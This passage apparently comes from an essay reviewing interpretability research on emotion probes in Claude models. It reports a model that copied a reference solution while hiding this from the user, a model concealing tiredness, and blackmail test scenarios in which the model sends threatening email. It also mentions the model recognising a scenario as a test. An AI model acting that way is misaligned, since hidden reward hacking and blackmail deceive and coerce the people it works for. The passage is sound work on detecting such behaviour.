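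Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, comes closest to the proposed cross-check. The company ran probes, including some for emotions, on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. An AI investigator then read many of the flagged transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions.

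A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution without telling the user. The translated activations described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. So an emotion probe did respond to at least one case of hidden reward hacking, although boredom is a strange label for what the model was doing, and Anthropic calls the match unexpected. The label fits much better in another transcript, where a probe for "feeling resigned" flagged a long optimisation session and the translations described tiredness that the model never mentioned.

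These examples answer only part of the question that Peiris raised. They pair emotion probes with translated activations instead of SAE features, and Anthropic warns that the translations can include things that are not in the activations. They also come from transcripts that an emotion probe had flagged, so we can't use them to count the cases of concealment that such probes missed. To do that, researchers would need to collect cases of concealment by other means and count how many had unusual emotion readouts.

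### Is it only character simulation?

Another objection is that the emotional label is correct but doesn't matter. Language models learn to predict stories, so they need to represent what characters feel. The "desperate" readout might therefore show only that Claude is writing a desperate character, as a novelist might.

Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors are part of general machinery for modelling characters, and that Claude probably inherited most of it from training on human text. They compared readouts just before the reply in the base model and the finished model. The readouts correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Later training consistently raised "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered "playful" and "spiteful".

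Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a language model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever it uses to model characters also helps determine what it does. A novelist can invent a blackmailer without sending any threats, but when Claude has access to an email account and writes that the Assistant sends an email, the email is sent. This reply seems right about functional significance, which concerns how the model produces its behaviour. It leaves open whether the model feels anything, as they say themselves.

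The objection still partly applies to the blackmail results, because that scenario reads like a thriller. A threatened machine, a secret affair and a deadline minutes away could all prompt the model to continue a familiar plot. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised the scenario as a test. The objection applies less to the coding transcripts, where the readout rose as the tests failed even though a request to add up a list of numbers contains no desperate character.
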